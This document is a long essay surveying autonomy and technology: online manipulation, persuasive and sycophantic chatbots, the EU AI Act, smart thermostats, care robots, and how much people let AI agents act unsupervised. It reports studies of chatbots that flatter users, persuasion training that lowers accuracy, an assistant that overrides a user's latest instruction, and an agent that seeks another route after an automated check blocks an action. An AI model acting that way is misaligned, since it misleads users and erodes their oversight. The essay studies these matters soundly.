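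In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that people can manipulate others openly. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter how sick with fear he and her mother will be if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a man openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion to him. Susser and colleagues would say that such people try to manipulate but fail to hide it, and that a target who knows about the influence can take it into account. This reply is hard to accept in the second case, because the colleague knows what the man is doing and still relapses.

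Klenk instead calls manipulation careless influence. Manipulators want a certain effect but do not choose their methods to help the other person see good reasons for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers the word "indifference" because "careless" makes manipulators sound lazy, and they may plan very carefully.

Susser and colleagues' account differs from Klenk's when a feed discloses how it chooses videos. Suppose an app displays this above each video: "We chose this because you watch stories about break-ins for longer when you are home alone." The viewer reads and understands the notice, and stays two hours longer than she meant to. Susser and colleagues would probably have to say that the app did not manipulate her, since it hid nothing. Klenk's account implies that it did, because the app chose the videos to keep her watching, whether or not she had a good reason to watch them.

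Klenk's answer seems better here, because the notice did not help the viewer stop. But his account may be too broad. A program that picks songs to keep people dancing is not designed to show them reasons either, and few dancers would object. The viewer's case seems worse partly because, on reflection, she would object to how the app held her attention.

The two accounts also differ when nobody intends the influence. The app's makers may have designed its software only to increase viewing time, and the software may have found the link with being home alone without their direction. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation requires an intention, which would be hard to find here. Klenk allows for manipulation without intention and, in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, mentions recommender systems in connection with it.

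In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. For example, a wife might play on her husband's vanity to get him to give up smoking, which he has wanted to do for years. She has manipulated him, but he now acts on the desire he wanted to act on. Klenk and Hancock conclude that critics need evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy, and cannot infer it from the definition of manipulation.

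### Chatbots that change people's minds

A feed can only select from what other people have made, while a chatbot can write a new argument for each person and respond to objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to the individual made less difference. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

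Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than campaign advertisements usually do. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In an ordinary election campaign, unlike in the experiment, people can close the chat and the other side also argues its case.

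A chatbot that gives people accurate facts and lets them question those facts seems to persuade them honestly. If it invents some of the facts, it deceives people. On Klenk's account, a company that trained a chatbot only to change people's minds would be manipulating them even when the chatbot's claims were true, because it chose those claims for their effect.

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering advice about a personal conflict made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated this advice more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trained its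 chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward it for flattering users.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique:

- aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
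- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Ordinary feeds mostly fall outside both bans. Viewers can see the list of recommended videos, watching one more does little harm, and it is hard to prove what a viewer would have done otherwise. The Act's introductory text also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The second ban's list of weaknesses does not include being tired or home alone. An app that detected when people in serious debt were most desperate,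 then offered them ruinous loans, would be a much clearer case of a banned practice.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, deals with feeds more directly. It requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling users. Their users can therefore switch to a less personal feed, but the law does not require that feed to serve users' goals any better.

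## Independence and self-direction at home and in care

People can't give up the heating in their home or the help they need to wash as easily as they can close an app whose feed they dislike. Autonomy includes independence, which is doing things without another person's help, and self-direction, which is having things done as one wishes. At home, people often have one without the other. Suppose an old man can't get out of the bath by himself, so he bathes in the evening when his carer visits. A motorised hoist that lifts him safely would make him more independent. But if his housing company lets the hoist run only between seven and eight in the morning, and cancels the carer, he loses the evening bath he prefers.

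### How a thermostat learns a routine

A learning thermostat records the temperatures residents choose and signs that somebody is home, such as movement. Its software uses patterns in these records to estimate when the home will be occupied, and heats it in advance. This saves energy in empty rooms, and someone with arthritis no longer has to turn a stiff dial.

In a hypothetical example, a woman has left home at about 8:15 on 18 of the last 20 weekdays. Her heating software estimates a 90% chance that the home is empty after 8:15, so it lowers the heating then. The next Tuesday she has flu and lies on the sofa, where the motion sensor can't detect her. She turns the heating up from her phone, which could mean that she is cold today or that she wants a warmer house every Tuesday, and the software has to determine which.

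*Learning Systems versus Future Everyday Domestic Life* (Viaene, Kuijer and Funk, 2021) cites research on people who lived with the Nest, a learning thermostat. The Nest often got their intentions wrong and changed its schedule in ways they did not want. They could correct the temperature, but they did not understand how the thermostat turned their adjustments into a schedule, so they could not tell how a correction would change it.

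For their own study, Viaene and colleagues imagined waking up, shopping for groceries, and heating and cooling the home in 2030, and wrote two versions of each scenario. In one version the software supports the resident's routine perfectly, and in the other something ordinary disrupts that routine. For example, a resident comes home early on a hot day and the system rushes to cool the house, but she is leaving again in five minutes. Another resident has a day off and gets up only to use the toilet, which the system may take as a signal to carry on with the morning routine.

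Four design researchers then commented on the scenarios. The scenarios are invented, so they can't show how often such things happen, but they suggest that better sensors would solve only part of the problem. A sensor can detect that somebody is out of bed but not that they mean to go back.

Residents may also adapt to the software. Viaene and colleagues note that most households with a robot vacuum make adjustments for it, such as moving cables and chairs. Someone whose heating goes off at eleven may start going to bed then, and the software will use that bedtime as evidence for its schedule. Sankaran and colleagues found little reactance to a thermostat, but their participants only watched videos and did not experience the cold themselves.

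### When the electricity company changes the temperature

Air conditioners can strain the electricity supply on hot afternoons, so some utilities pay households for permission to adjust their thermostats at those times. This is called direct load control. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* (2022) explains that customers give up control for a small number of events and can often override the utility's settings.

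Xcel Energy confirmed that 22,000 of its customers in Colorado were unable to change their thermostats for hours on 30 August 2022, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. One man's thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) while it was 90°F (32°C) outside, and some people reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) says that customers could normally override the company's settings, but not during an "energy emergency". They had received $100 for joining the programme and $25 a year. Boston 25 News reports that Xcel had never locked the thermostats before in the programme's six years.

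Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary, which is a fair point. But customers who had been able to override every earlier event may not have realised that they had agreed to a lock. They also didn't choose the hours, unlike the woman who locked her phone in a box.

The lock was also meant to protect other customers. If too many people override at once, the power may go out and leave everyone without air conditioning. This argument resembles the one for limiting a dangerous driver's speed, and it can justify a lock in a real emergency. But it is a poor reason to lock the thermostats of people who could be seriously harmed by heat, so a utility should at least exempt them.

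Most people seem to accept the milder version. NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) describes a pilot in which the opt-out rate was 13% for summer events and 6% for winter events. Blonz and colleagues (2025) studied a thermostat feature that raises the temperature setting when electricity is most expensive. The feature cut the air conditioner's running time in those hours by about 44 minutes, or 88%, and customers did not often override it.

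A low override rate could mean that people approve of the change, or that they are out or don't notice it. The discomfort falls mainly on people at home during the day, so an average can hide their experience. Some people object by leaving the programme. Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled* reports that a further 13% of homes with a smart thermostat have taken part in such programmes but no longer do.

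*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* analyses about 5,000 American households and finds that overrides depended on the weather, indoor temperature, housing type and the household's earlier experience of demand-flexibility events and overrides. It describes anticipating and reducing overrides as critical to a programme's success. A utility could reduce them by making events milder, which would suit residents, but it could also work against residents by making the override button harder to find.

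### Electricity as a community's decision

An override button lets a household control its own thermostat, but some decisions about electricity concern a whole community. *Governing AI in Electricity Systems* (Niet, van Est and Veraart, 2021) examines the work of system operators, the public utilities that run the network and balance supply with demand. As more power comes from wind and sun, operators can use home batteries and electric cars to store surplus power and release it during a shortage. AI can advise operators when to do this or do it for them.

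Niet and colleagues warn that if AI does a task for operators, the operators may have few or no ways to depart from the programmed path. They may need to do so during a cyberattack, for instance, but another company may own the program. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required that people always be able to intervene, but Niet and colleagues objected that it set no limits on how far operators could automate.

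Members of energy cooperatives that run local renewable projects could have the same problem. Suppose 200 households vote to keep a fifth of their stored electricity for neighbours who rely on medical equipment, but their software sells all of it in the evening, when prices are high. A member can disconnect their own battery, but that leaves even less for the neighbours. The vote has an effect only if somebody can change the software.

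Väänänen and colleagues describe managing power systems as a community-level decision that AI influences. In Portland, Oregon, a utility plans to fit more than 575 buildings with devices such as controllable thermostats and water heaters. According to NREL's *Automation is key to managing a more complex power grid*, these devices would "run with a collective purpose", which is to make the grid more flexible. Residents may well share that purpose, but they also need a say in how much discomfort to accept for it.

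### Two people and one thermostat

One of the design researchers pointed out to Viaene and colleagues that people who live together may want different temperatures. If one person wants 18°C and the other 22°C, a thermostat that learns from both may settle on 20°C and please neither. If it follows the latest command, the more persistent person sets the temperature. In many homes, whoever installed the system and holds the password probably decides. Another researcher worried about a former partner who still has access and uses it to run up bills or set off alarms at night.

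Software has no good way of deciding whose comfort matters more, so the residents should decide, and the system should help them do so. It could give every adult the same control, show who changed each setting, and let residents remove the access of anyone who moves out. Separate settings for each room would avoid some disputes. In the rest, a sick person's need for warmth should come before someone else's preference for a cool house.

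Equal control is harder to arrange when the machine monitors people. For example, a camera installed to detect a husband's falls also films his wife. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns in the Development*, a paper on smart homes for frail older adults, says that people who live together need to discuss their collective privacy.

### When someone refuses a tablet

A robot that reminds people to take their medicine can help them live alone for longer, but they will sometimes refuse a dose. Suppose a woman refuses her morning water tablet because it makes her need the toilet often and she is about to take a long bus journey. The robot could accept her refusal, try to persuade her, or tell her daughter or a nurse.

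It seems right for the robot to obey her here, perhaps with another reminder when she gets home. She knows what the tablet does, she has a good reason, and a few hours' delay will probably do little harm. Obeying would be wrong if she had refused only because she thought she had already taken the tablet. The robot could then tell her that today's compartment in her pillbox is still full, which corrects her mistake but leaves the decision to her.

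Persuasion is acceptable if it helps her decide. The robot might remind her once that her ankles swelled the last time she missed a tablet. If it repeats this every two minutes or displays a sad face, the aim is to wear her down or make her feel guilty. Klenk would call that manipulation even though taking the tablet is good for her.

Telling her daughter may lead the teacher to take tablets only to avoid an argument on the phone, though it may look milder because she can still refuse. Under Laitinen and Sahlgren's conditions for paternalism, the harm must be substantial and there must be no less restrictive method that works. One late water tablet does not meet these conditions, but several missed doses of a drug that prevents strokes might.

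The best arrangement is for her to decide beforehand which missed medicines the robot should report, and to whom. It should still warn her before each report. The robot is then following her own decision, and she can change the rule if she finds it humiliating.

### Protecting people from their own wishes

Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, cites two pairs of writers, Amanda and Noel Sharkey, and Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who both observe that protecting people's physical welfare may sometimes limit how far a robot should respect their autonomy. Sorell and Draper give the example of a suicidal request, and see a good moral reason to program the robot not to comply.

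This argument is convincing when a robot refuses to fetch an overdose, because the robot is declining to help with something irreversible. But it does not justify much interference with the teacher. A robot that blocks the door until she swallows her tablet is using force against her to prevent a much smaller harm.

According to Tamir, Sharkey and Sharkey also fear that care robots could treat older people as objects, distress those who realise that their companion is a machine, or lead people to prefer the robot to human company. They judge deception mainly by its consequences. They consider it wrong if it leads people to overestimate what the robot can do or feel, but accept that a harmless pretence that benefits the person may be acceptable. Robert and Linda Sparrow hold that intending to deceive is unethical even when it is well meant. They would presumably object to a robot that says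 it will be disappointed if the teacher skips her tablet, even if this persuades her to take it.

### Whether dementia changes the answer

Dementia gradually reduces people's capacity to make decisions, so carers need to reassess it over time. Tamir wants carers to seek consent whenever the person can still give it. When the person can't, somebody else should decide, guided by the person's earlier wishes and values and by their best interests. Some ethicists propose a sliding scale on which riskier decisions require more capacity. If the same scale applies to refusals, a man with moderate dementia might have enough capacity to refuse a vitamin pill but not his insulin.

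As a person's dementia gets worse, a robot that gives out medicine should refer more of their refusals to a human, particularly when the medicine is important. But it should not treat every refusal as a symptom. If a woman has disliked sleeping tablets all her life, refusing one now fits her values, and whoever decides for her should take that into account.

Persuasion becomes more dangerous in care because a robot that simulates feelings will probably be most persuasive to people who can't tell that the feelings are simulated. Tamir points out that recognising that a human-like robot is a machine may take more mental capacity than companionship would otherwise require. Telling people that it is a machine may help them consent, but it may also weaken the trust that makes the robot useful. Tamir would accept the minimum deception necessary for the person's well-being, if it does no more harm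 to their dignity and autonomy than human carers would. But reminders don't require deception, since a device that looks like a clock can give them.

### The same word in robot ethics and medical ethics

The fields that deal with care robots also use "autonomy" differently. According to Tamir, robot ethics typically uses the word to mean the machine's independence, while medical ethics uses it to mean the patient's control over their own life, which informed consent is supposed to protect.

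Tamir concludes that neither robot ethics nor medical ethics is enough by itself, because robot ethics covers too little about patients and medical ethics is poorly equipped to deal with how engineers design a machine. Tamir's proposed remedy includes asking patients to consent to a robot only after they have learned what it does, how independently it acts and what the alternatives are.

### What the robots can do by themselves

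A robot must be able to recognise a person's refusal to comply with it. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) reviews 70 studies, from January 2019 to July 2023, of robots that help people through social interaction, for example by teaching children or encouraging exercise. It records whether the robot or a human operator handled each function. The table gives the share of studies, rounded to whole percentages.

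| Function | Robot handles it | Person handles it | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| Hearing | 29% | 17% | 54% |
| Touch | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| Movement | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Speech and sounds | 59% | 17% | 24% |

Robots were about twice as likely to speak without an operator as to listen without one. In 43% of the studies where robots used speech or sounds, they did not use hearing. One robot could detect whether somebody had answered but not respond to what they said, so "yes" and "leave me alone" would have had the same effect. Many of the robots without hearing responded to touch, which may be a more reliable way to refuse, since a large "no" button works even in a noisy room.

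Maure and Bruno class the robots in 69% of the studies as fully autonomous. The share is high partly because they count a robot that recites a fixed script as fully autonomous if nobody has to operate it, and partly because their search favoured robots with some autonomy. Where people did operate some or all of the robot's functions, the user knew about it in fewer than half of the studies, so someone who thinks she is refusing a machine may be refusing a researcher who is controlling it.

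The studies also provide little evidence about daily life with a care robot. Only 11% included people aged 65 or over, 9% took place in homes, and 69% consisted of a single session. None lasted more than a year. The review is too early to cover robots that use large language models, which can hold much freer conversations. Understanding more words should help a robot recognise when someone refuses, but it could also help the robot persuade that person to change their mind.

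### What residents, patients and carers want

Relatives and older people often judge the same technology differently. According to the paper on smart homes for frail older adults, some research has found that caregivers see more benefit in smart home technology than older people do, because older people feel they may manage without it. Family members have said it would help their relatives do more by themselves. A daughter may therefore install sensors to support her father's independence when he would rather risk a fall than have them.

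In *Cautious optimism*, a study of what members of the public think about medical AI, one participant wanted "to be able to opt in or opt out at any time". Another expected a system to check that a carer could act for somebody else. These wishes can conflict when a patient wants to opt out and the carer wants the system to stay on. Even a carer who has the login should be able to overrule the patient only if the patient can no longer decide.

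Tamir cites a review in which nursing staff welcomed robots that could help with physically demanding work but had mixed feelings about leaving social tasks to them. The staff also wanted ultimate control over the robots, as did some of the care workers Retzer and Niessen interviewed. The studies in the review were small, and residents may not want the same things as staff. For example, a resident who needs help at night might prefer a robot that does not have to wait for a nurse's permission.

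### When there is nobody else to help

Keeping such machines out to protect people's autonomy can leave them dependent on scarce human help. A woman who can't get out of bed by herself may have to stay there until a carer arrives at ten. If a robot could lift her at seven, she would have more say over her morning. For this reason, Formosa counts help with everyday tasks among the ways robots can improve autonomy. Tamir adds that a robot can answer the same question twenty times without getting irritated, and that some people may find a machine less embarrassing than a human carer.

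This is a strong argument for machines that reduce the need for help, but some do not. Tamir describes research by James Wright at a Japanese nursing home that was trying out care robots. The robots failed to save labour, and staff lost some of their time with residents to new tasks that involved more contact with the robots. Later robots may do better, but a care home should check that they save labour before it cuts staff.

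The argument also relies on the alternative to a robot being a long wait, which depends partly on how much a society spends on carers. Tamir imagines insurers charging more for human care than for robot care. People who can afford only the robot may still be better off than with no help, but they have not chosen it over a person, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they would prefer. If she could choose either, the woman might want the robot to get her out of bed at seven and a person to go for a walk with her in the afternoon.

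## AI agents that act on a person's behalf

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is software built around an AI model that takes actions through other programs and websites. In one morning, an agent on a woman's computer could order her groceries, reply to her doctor's receptionist and move money between her accounts, whereas a robot that lifts her out of bed does one job in one home. Definitions vary, even among developers. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI defines agents by how independently they accomplish tasks, while Anthropic defines them by the model's control over how it does the work.

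People usually give an agent a goal and leave the steps to it. Suppose the woman asks for a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding. The agent may have to find the booking in her email, choose between an early start and a long stopover, pay a cancellation fee and tell her sister the new arrival time. Formosa's imaginary robot also made hundreds of decisions while bringing Sally her tea, but Sally did not want to make any of them. The woman may well care about the stopover and what the agent tells her sister. She could not have given instructions about either, because she did not know they would come up.

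The stakes can also change from one minute to the next. A thermostat only controls the temperature, so its designers can decide in advance how much authority it should have. An agent with access to an inbox may deal with a restaurant booking and then with a biopsy result. Having to approve every step would make the booking a chore, but an agent that never asks may reply to the hospital without consulting the user. Users often don't know what to expect. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

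### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels with a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, its tools and the request are the same at every level, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | How the research gets done |
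|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan everything and call on the agent for help | The user reads and analyses, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises an article |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning, edit the agent's work and take over at any time | The agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice and request changes, but not necessarily take over | The agent leads, and asks which topics to explore further |
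| 4 | Approver | Give permission or supply something the agent lacks, such as a password | The agent chooses the data and proposes a format for the user to accept or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Watch, or switch the agent off | The agent produces the whole report without asking |

The step from consultant (level 3) to approver (level 4) is easy to overlook because the agent asks the user questions at both levels. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. A level 4 agent picks a short document with bullet points and asks whether that is all right. The user can still say no, but the agent has already narrowed the choice. At level 5 the user can only stop the agent, so somebody who dislikes one paragraph has to accept it or abandon the report.

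Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow enough task. They propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate when they give the agent a new tool. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

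The test Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning a level is less convincing. Testers would first run the agent without help, then involve a user more and more until the agent reached a target score. An agent that never asks for help and usually fails would need a lot of involvement to pass, so it would get a low level. Yet its users would have few chances to correct it, and it would make more mistakes than a better agent.

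### What an agent can do and what it does unasked

An agent's level of autonomy does not show how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues therefore separate autonomy from agency, which in an agent depends largely on its tools. An agent that only runs calculations in the background all day has a lot of autonomy but very little agency. One that can browse the web, run code and edit files, but keeps stopping to ask for its user's opinion, has more agency and less autonomy.

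Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add five levels of agency:

1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It also uses safe tools on its own system, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

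Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should generally have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. They describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries for a supervisor. It needs no permission because it cannot alter any official record. Similarly, the woman's travel agent could compare flights all week and reserve a seat she can cancel for free, all without asking, but it would ask before it pays.

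Her approval would not make the payment easier to undo. As Safin and Balta point out, whether someone can reverse an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Her approval helps only if she is likely to notice a mistake.

### An experiment on asking only in risky cases

Horvitz's rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing suggests that an agent should ask when a mistake would be serious. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such an agent. The 450 American participants first supplied real personal information, including things they wanted to keep from certain people. An agent then wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives.

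One version of the agent asked for approval before it sent any message, and participants could edit each draft. Another sent every message without letting participants intervene. The third sent most messages by itself but asked first when a separate AI model detected sensitive information. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the agent could use all of the participant's information, only the part that was not sensitive, or none, which made nine groups of 50 participants.

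People felt more in control of the agent that asked only in risky cases than of the one that always asked. The difference was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84), so the effect could have been slight. They also reported more trust in it and less concern about privacy. The agent that never asked did not differ significantly from the one that always asked in trust, privacy concern or willingness to use it.

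The participants with the selective agent felt more in control but had less control. They could stop only the messages that the detector flagged, whereas people whose agent always asked could stop any message. Zhang and colleagues checked all 2,250 messages and found that the detector had missed 61 of those containing sensitive information, or about 16%. When the selective agent wrote one of these, it sent it without asking. The result resembles the game in which players felt more in control while the computer ignored some of their commands.

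Selective asking might still have helped people notice privacy leaks. Among people whose agent asked selectively, 68% correctly identified whether it had leaked private information, compared with 62% of those whose agent always asked and 58% of those whose agent never asked. But about 150 people used each version, so the six-point gap between selective asking and always asking could easily be due to chance.

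Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people out. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the agents wrote only about five messages per participant. Perhaps people also prefer an agent that stops to ask at the right moment to one that asks for approval even to send "see you on Monday". The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and no private information reached a real colleague, so it doesn't show how people would feel after a year, or after a leak that ended a friendship.

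### What people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covered a much wider range of tasks, though its participants only imagined the agents. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an agent to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area of life | Average amount wanted |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
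| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Answers varied widely around the averages. In personal finance, 17% of answers favoured handing over the entire task and 19% favoured handing over none of it. Even in mental health, where people were most reluctant, one answer in ten favoured complete automation. Even if developers set a separate default for each area, it would therefore suit many users badly.

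People who trusted the agent more with a task wanted it to do more, by nearly half a point for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. People who worried more about privacy did not want less automation once the analysis controlled for trust and other factors. They may have thought the automation was worth the loss of privacy, or that they could no longer prevent that loss.

The paper separates four things that a single rating of automation would mix together. In the case of the flight, they are:

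- execution, or how much of the searching and booking the agent does
- collaboration, or how involved the woman stays while it does this
- leadership, or how far the agent directs the work, for example by suggesting that she travel a day earlier
- authority, or who has the final say before any money leaves her account.

A person might let an agent do nearly all of a task and still keep all the authority over it. In one study, participants who wanted the agent to take the lead also tended to want it to do more of the task, but wanting to stay involved was unrelated to how much they would hand over. One participant wanted an agent to arrange an appointment but ask before confirming it. Another wanted proof that an agent had cancelled a subscription.

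The paper calls the mix of delegation and final say that many participants favoured "bounded autonomy". The evidence that they wanted the work done for them is stronger than the evidence that they wanted the final say. The survey measured execution, collaboration and leadership with rating scales, but its findings on authority come from written answers. Participants asked the agent to carry out a task or produce the result itself in 48% of the 2,156 usable answers, and explicitly mentioned approving, choosing or overriding in fewer than 9%. Some probably took their final say for granted, and others may not have thought about it because they were asked only how they would like the AI to do the task.

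### What programmers approve and interrupt

Most records of how people use agents come from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. For a long time, it asked before most actions unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%.

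These figures suggest that experienced users check fewer actions beforehand and step in more often while the agent is working. This is still supervision, and perhaps a better kind, since people can ignore routine steps. But only people who liked the agent enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions, so the change may partly reflect who stayed. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted when it mattered.

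Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous requests, because most requests may be harmless. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic also ran a test with dangerous commands. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

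The fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh, so rest alone would not make them good supervisors. Many may not have recognised the danger. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. People may read a plan more carefully because it describes the whole task in words they understand, while a single command may mean little to them.

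Anthropic has responded by removing most of these requests. Since August 2026 it has been making an automated check the default on most paid Claude Code plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that this is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

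The comparison comes from a company that sells the agent, and it concerns danger, which is only one reason a person might want to be asked. An email telling the woman's sister that the woman will miss the rehearsal dinner might rightly pass a check of this kind, because nothing in it is dangerous. The woman might still have wanted to make that decision, or at least to tell her sister herself.

### How approval becomes routine

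Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why people rarely refuse an agent's requests even when they can. They first point out that the user must supervise the agent while trying to finish their own work. Each request interrupts that work, and saying yes is the quickest way to get back to it.

Judging an agent's request properly takes much longer than approving it. The user has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done, understand the task well enough to spot an error, and foresee what the action might lead to. The agent also produces text faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychological distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage quick thinking, and people do not easily switch to slow thinking when an unusual request appears among fifty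 ordinary ones.

Human supervision of agents can get worse over the years. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to agents, and add a danger that the operators she described did not face. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train the next version, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

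Approval at the end of a task can fail too. *When History Overrides Intent* examines assistants that let their picture of a user from earlier conversations override the user's latest instruction. In its experiment with 360 people, the assistant sometimes interfered by writing a letter that suspended an arrangement instead of cancelling it. Of the people given this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who still gave cancellation as their final intention. Many of the others may have been persuaded that suspension was wiser, but those 11 approved a letter they did not want.

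Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. An agent could group related actions so that the user reviews them together, or ask for the user's view before showing its own. Employers could test supervisors with planted errors, give them regular breaks and unaided practice, and make sure that whoever approves an action does not profit from it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers might misuse records of how carefully people review. Most of the measures for employers would not help the woman with the flight, who has no colleague to take over when she tires of her agent's questions.

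One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine shows its user a list, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. The rise in interruptions among experienced programmers suggests that people do adapt somewhat. They can still suffer from approval fatigue, because someone can become a better supervisor over months and still pay less attention at the end of each afternoon. Much of the paper's evidence comes from chatbots, older kinds of automation and users' own accounts, so the size of the problem with agents remains uncertain.

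### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh had already argued, with Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, that nobody should build the most autonomous agents at all. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), has in mind agents that can write and run their own code without a person limiting what they do. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

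1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. People give up the most control to a fully autonomous agent.
3. Agents that keep people meaningfully involved offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

Therefore, developers should build partly autonomous agents and leave fully autonomous ones alone.

The first premise is plausible if agents differ only in their autonomy. An agent that can send any email without asking can send every email that an agent needing permission can, plus those its user would have refused. But agents often differ in other ways. Safin and Balta's agent that monitors legislation is more autonomous than one that asks before every bank transfer, but much less dangerous. Developers can reduce the risk without adding human oversight by limiting what an agent can access and letting it take only reversible actions.

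This reply is a good argument against banning every agent that works unsupervised. It is a weaker argument against banning the agents that the 2025 paper describes, because an agent that can only read public documents is not fully autonomous by the paper's definition, even though its user may be only an observer by Feng and colleagues' definition. The two sides may therefore agree about the legislation monitor, but they disagree about whether anyone should remove such limits.

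Reversibility also has limits. The woman can cancel a hotel room, but she can't take back an email her sister has read. An agent might make a hundred small changes to a family's accounts, each easy to undo, and leave the family with a week's work finding out which to reverse. Safin and Balta themselves consider agents hardest to deploy when they take consequential actions with little supervision, especially where the law requires oversight.

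The third premise depends on how well people supervise. If a user approves whatever the agent proposes, a partly autonomous agent may be nearly as risky as a fully autonomous one. Feng and colleagues make this point about an agent that can earn money by itself once its user clicks to approve. The later paper's evidence on routine approval therefore weakens the earlier paper's argument, unless the proposed remedies work. Developers can't justify a powerful agent simply by adding an approval button, although this doesn't make full autonomy any safer.

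### Agents that exceed their authority

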